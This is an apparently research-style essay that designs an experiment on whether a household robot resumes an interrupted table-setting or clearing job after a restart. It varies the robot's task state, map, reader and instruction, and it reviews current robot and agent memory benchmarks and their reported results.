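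Setting and clearing a table are useful test tasks because a half-set table looks the same during both. Suppose the table has six chairs. In half of the runs, the table starts bare and a person tells the robot to set four places. In the other half, four places are already set and a person tells the robot to clear them and return the clean plates to the cupboard. The experimenters end the episode by cutting the power when exactly two places are set. The robot later restarts in another room, where it can't see the table.

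Before the restart, the experimenters vary four things:

- **Task state.** They keep it or erase it. Erasing has to cover every copy of the goal, including summaries and any text left in a language model's input.
- **Map.** They keep it or restore the version from just before the task. The event log has to go back with it, because a reader could work out the goal from an entry such as "placed second plate".
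- **Reader.** They keep it or replace it with one that has no standing objectives, such as "finish interrupted jobs" or "set a place at every chair". The replacement must still be able to carry out a goal it finds in a store, or it would do nothing whatever the stores contained.
- **Instruction.** They give no new instruction or an unrelated one, such as fetching a pair of glasses.

This makes 16 combinations. Ten runs of each, for both setting and clearing, would take 320 runs, so it would make sense to start in simulation. Changing one thing at a time would take fewer runs but could miss a goal stored in two places. If the robot can recover the goal from either the task state or the log, erasing only one may change nothing.

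The table shows what each hypothesis predicts when the robot gets no new instruction. "Resumes" means the robot continues the job it had, so it sets places in one group and clears them in the other. The preference in the last row is for six places every evening.

| Where the goal is | Nothing changed | Task state erased | Map restored | Reader replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task state | Resumes | Doesn't resume | Resumes | Resumes |
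| Map and log | Resumes | Resumes | Doesn't resume | Resumes |
| Reader | Sets six places in both groups | Sets six places | Sets six places | Does nothing |
| User preferences | Sets six places in both groups | Sets six places | Sets six places | Sets six places |

Deleting the preference in some extra runs would confirm the last row.

The goal might also depend on the log and the reader together. A reader with the rule "finish interrupted jobs" could use the log to work out which job to finish. The robot would then resume the job if nothing had changed, but not if the experimenters had either restored the map and log or replaced the reader.

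The unrelated instruction tests whether the old goal can survive a new one. A task state that can hold only one goal would lose the table goal as soon as someone asked for the glasses. If it can hold several, the robot could deliver the glasses and then go back to the table.

### Ruling out other explanations

A robot may finish an interrupted job because it tidies any untidy scene, without remembering the goal. To check for this, the experimenters could recreate the half-set table themselves and start a robot that has never had a job there. If 70% of the interrupted robots finish setting the table, but 60% of the robots with no earlier job do too, memory of the goal can account for only about 10 percentage points of the 70%.

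Training can create a similar problem. Shah, Li and colleagues warn in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* that policies trained on demonstrations can learn accidental links between past observations and actions. If every half-set table in the training data ended up with four places, a policy might set four places without having kept any goal. It would probably also do so in the clearing group, which would reveal the problem.

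In another set of runs, a person could cancel the job just before the power cut. The table would look the same, but a robot that kept track of its goals should leave it alone.

The experimenters also need to record what the robot reads. In an ablation of 450 episodes, *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* reports that removing two object-tracking tools lowered success by 49 points on tasks that later retrieved the tools' results, but changed it by only 1.5 points on tasks that never retrieved them. If erasing the task state has no effect, the goal may be stored elsewhere, or the robot may never have consulted the task state.

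### Recall and pursuit

A robot may be able to report an old goal without acting on it. If someone asks what it was doing before the power failed, it could search its log and answer "setting the table for four", then stay on its charging dock. That robot recalls the goal, but it is pursuing the goal only if the goal changes what it does when nobody mentions it. Experimenters should therefore ask about the goal only after the run, since the question could serve as a reminder.

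Psychologists have studied both recall and resumption in people by giving them a series of tasks and interrupting some of them. Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, combined results from 59 publications. People didn't remember interrupted tasks better than finished ones, but they did tend to resume them. In a 1969 study they describe, some patients with severe amnesia resumed a puzzle that they couldn't recall. But the patients may have been bored during the 20-minute wait, and the experimenter's manner may have influenced them. A robot study would need to rule out the same kinds of explanation, which is another reason to include robots that never had the job.

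### What to measure

The main measure would be unprompted return, or how often the robot goes to the table without being told to and makes a change that advances its old job. This should be scored separately from success, because a robot that drops a plate on the way has still pursued the goal. Where the robot stops is also evidence, since setting exactly four places at a table with six chairs is better evidence of the original goal than setting six.

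A second measure is how much difficulty it takes to make the robot give up. The experimenters could move the remaining plates farther away, close a door, or start the robot with a low battery, then compare when it gives up with when a newly instructed robot does. If the newly instructed robot will travel 40 metres for a plate and the restarted one only 10, the old goal still affects behaviour but more weakly. Travelling far isn't enough to show memory, since a fixed rule could send a robot any distance.

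The length of the interruption could also matter. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* proposes that people rely more on working memory after short interruptions, and that after long ones they rely more on reconstructing the situation from what they see. A similar robot test could compare a one-minute gap with a day-long gap during which residents move some of the plates.

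### What current benchmarks measure

Researchers already have several large tests of robot memory, mostly using robot arms at a table. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has 16 simulated tasks in four groups, with 1,600 demonstrations for training. The tasks involve counting repeated actions, tracking hidden objects, identifying an object from an earlier cue, and copying a demonstrated movement. In one task, a robot watches a video in which containers cover several cubes and then swap places. The robot must then uncover the cube of a given colour.

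π0.5, a leading policy without memory, succeeded 17.9% of the time. The researchers built 14 memory designs on it, and the best reached 44.5%. That design supplied features from evenly spaced past images to the policy. People scored 90.5% when they chose each action from a list and software carried it out perfectly.

Much of the difficulty was in deciding what to do next. A version of the policy succeeded 84.1% of the time when the simulator supplied each correct subgoal and the object's position in the image, and 32.7% of the time when a trained vision-language model chose the subgoals.

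*RoboMemArena* (Lei, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks, averaging 1,076 steps, with 26 in simulation and 5 on a real two-armed robot. The simulated tasks involve moving objects between similar containers, remembering what is in closed drawers, counting actions such as pouring, and doing steps in order. The researchers count 104 of the 151 subtasks as depending on something the robot can no longer see.

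In its developers' tests, PrediMem, which stores recent images and selected key images, completed 38.5% of the simulated tasks, compared with 21.5% for π0.5. On the real robot, the rates were 52% and 20%, with ten attempts per task. Even with ground-truth planning, success in simulation was only 46.1%, so many failures must have come from carrying out the movements. This is a good reason to score whether a robot returns to a task separately from whether it completes it.

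*RoboMME-Interference* (Rathi, 2026) comes closer to using a history that spans several episodes. It uses nine RoboMME tasks in which the robot needs information from an earlier demonstration. Only the stored history changes, and it is either empty or contains the relevant demonstration followed by 0, 1, 3 or 7 sessions from unrelated tasks. The table shows success rates for three of the 12 systems, with 450 episodes per condition.

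| Memory | Empty | Relevant session only | 1 unrelated | 3 unrelated | 7 unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced images | 18.2% | 45.3% | 38.4% | 30.0% | 19.3% |
| Written subgoals with image positions | 20.7% | 34.2% | 32.0% | 26.4% | 26.0% |
| Key images and subgoals (MemER) | 18.2% | 32.2% | 27.8% | 22.9% | 21.3% |

With seven unrelated sessions, the first system did hardly better than with no history. Rathi then added a step that selected the session most similar to the robot's current view, and success stayed between 43.6% and 44.7% no matter how many unrelated sessions there were. The information had already been in memory, but the policy couldn't retrieve it. The relevant session was fairly easy to find here because the robot's view resembled the demonstration, which may not be true in a home.

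### Does any benchmark leave out the instruction?

None of these three benchmarks tests whether a robot pursues a goal without an instruction. In RoboMME, the policy π(*a* | *l*, *o*, *M*) takes the instruction *l*, the current observation *o* and the memory *M* as inputs. Rathi reuses RoboMME's policies and tasks. In RoboMemArena, PrediMem's planner receives the instruction again at every call.

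Several other benchmarks also give the robot a goal. *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (2026) separates an experience phase from a later request phase across 53 tasks, but each phase has its own instruction. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) tests whether what a robot has observed helps with a task it receives afterwards. *EMBER-Bench* (2026) looks at moments when the robot has the goal and the current view but also needs the history to choose its next action. Even the pending jobs in RoboCasa-Mem, by Chen and colleagues, belong to a single instructed episode.

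*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) describes a set of robot tasks with a gap between the instruction and the action. A person tells the robot that its view will be blocked while someone shuffles the objects, and that it should restore the original arrangement when it can see again. The robot has to wait, but the instruction specifies when to act, and the task doesn't require the instruction to be erased during the gap.

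### The closest published experiments

Text-based software agents have had more direct tests of delayed goals. In PM-Bench, an agent must carry out 81 tasks at the right times over a simulated week of 80 steps, while ignoring 74 lures. The best of eight setups had an F1 score of 65.1%. A setup with a running to-do list scored 62.8%, with fewer false alarms.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* compares different kinds of memory on the same benchmark, PM-Bench. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the F1 score was 52.2% without added memory, 66.2% when the agent could search past text, and 76.0% with a separate store of pending intentions. Comparing text search with the intention store resembles comparing a log with a task state. However, unlike a robot on its charging dock, the agent in PM-Bench gets a menu of possible actions at every step, which regularly prompts it to consider whether something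 is due.

*Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), which is about computer-using agents and not the household robot called CarryOn, comes even closer to erasing a task state. The researchers hid the agent's records of goals and unmet requirements but left its completed progress visible, and the agent's score fell substantially. The test shows that those records help an agent finish a task, but it does not show whether the agent would return to the task in a later episode.

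Robot experiments have varied other parts of the design. In its deletion replay, *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* cleanly removes one period from a robot's memory, but measures only how well the robot finds objects. The *Meituan-Robotics-0* demonstration shows a robot resuming an interrupted job, but doesn't compare this with a case in which the robot's task state is missing. Senthilkumaran and colleagues test repairs to finished steps, but only while the original task is still under way.

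In *MemBodied* (2026), carrying a robot's memory into the next episode instead of resetting it lowered average success on five tasks from 50.0% to 36.8%. A robot still pursuing its old goal might do worse on a new task, but so might one confused by old information. The researchers favour interference as an explanation, and they had trained the system with a fresh memory in every episode. To tell pursuit from confusion, someone would have to check whether the robot's wrong actions advanced its previous task.

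*ReuseMem* (Kang, Jung and colleagues, 2026) may be the best starting point for the table experiment. It records a scene, then restores the same simulated world and memory before giving the robot each of two different goals. Its system achieved both goals for 60.5% of 200 recordings, compared with 36.0% for a version that used evenly spaced images. The robot could therefore behave differently depending on the instruction, even though its memory was the same.

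Every run in that experiment has an instruction, the reader never changes, and the initial recording doesn't contain an unfinished job. But Kang and colleagues can already restore the world and the memory together. Researchers could record an interrupted job instead, restore it the same way, and add a third run with no instruction.
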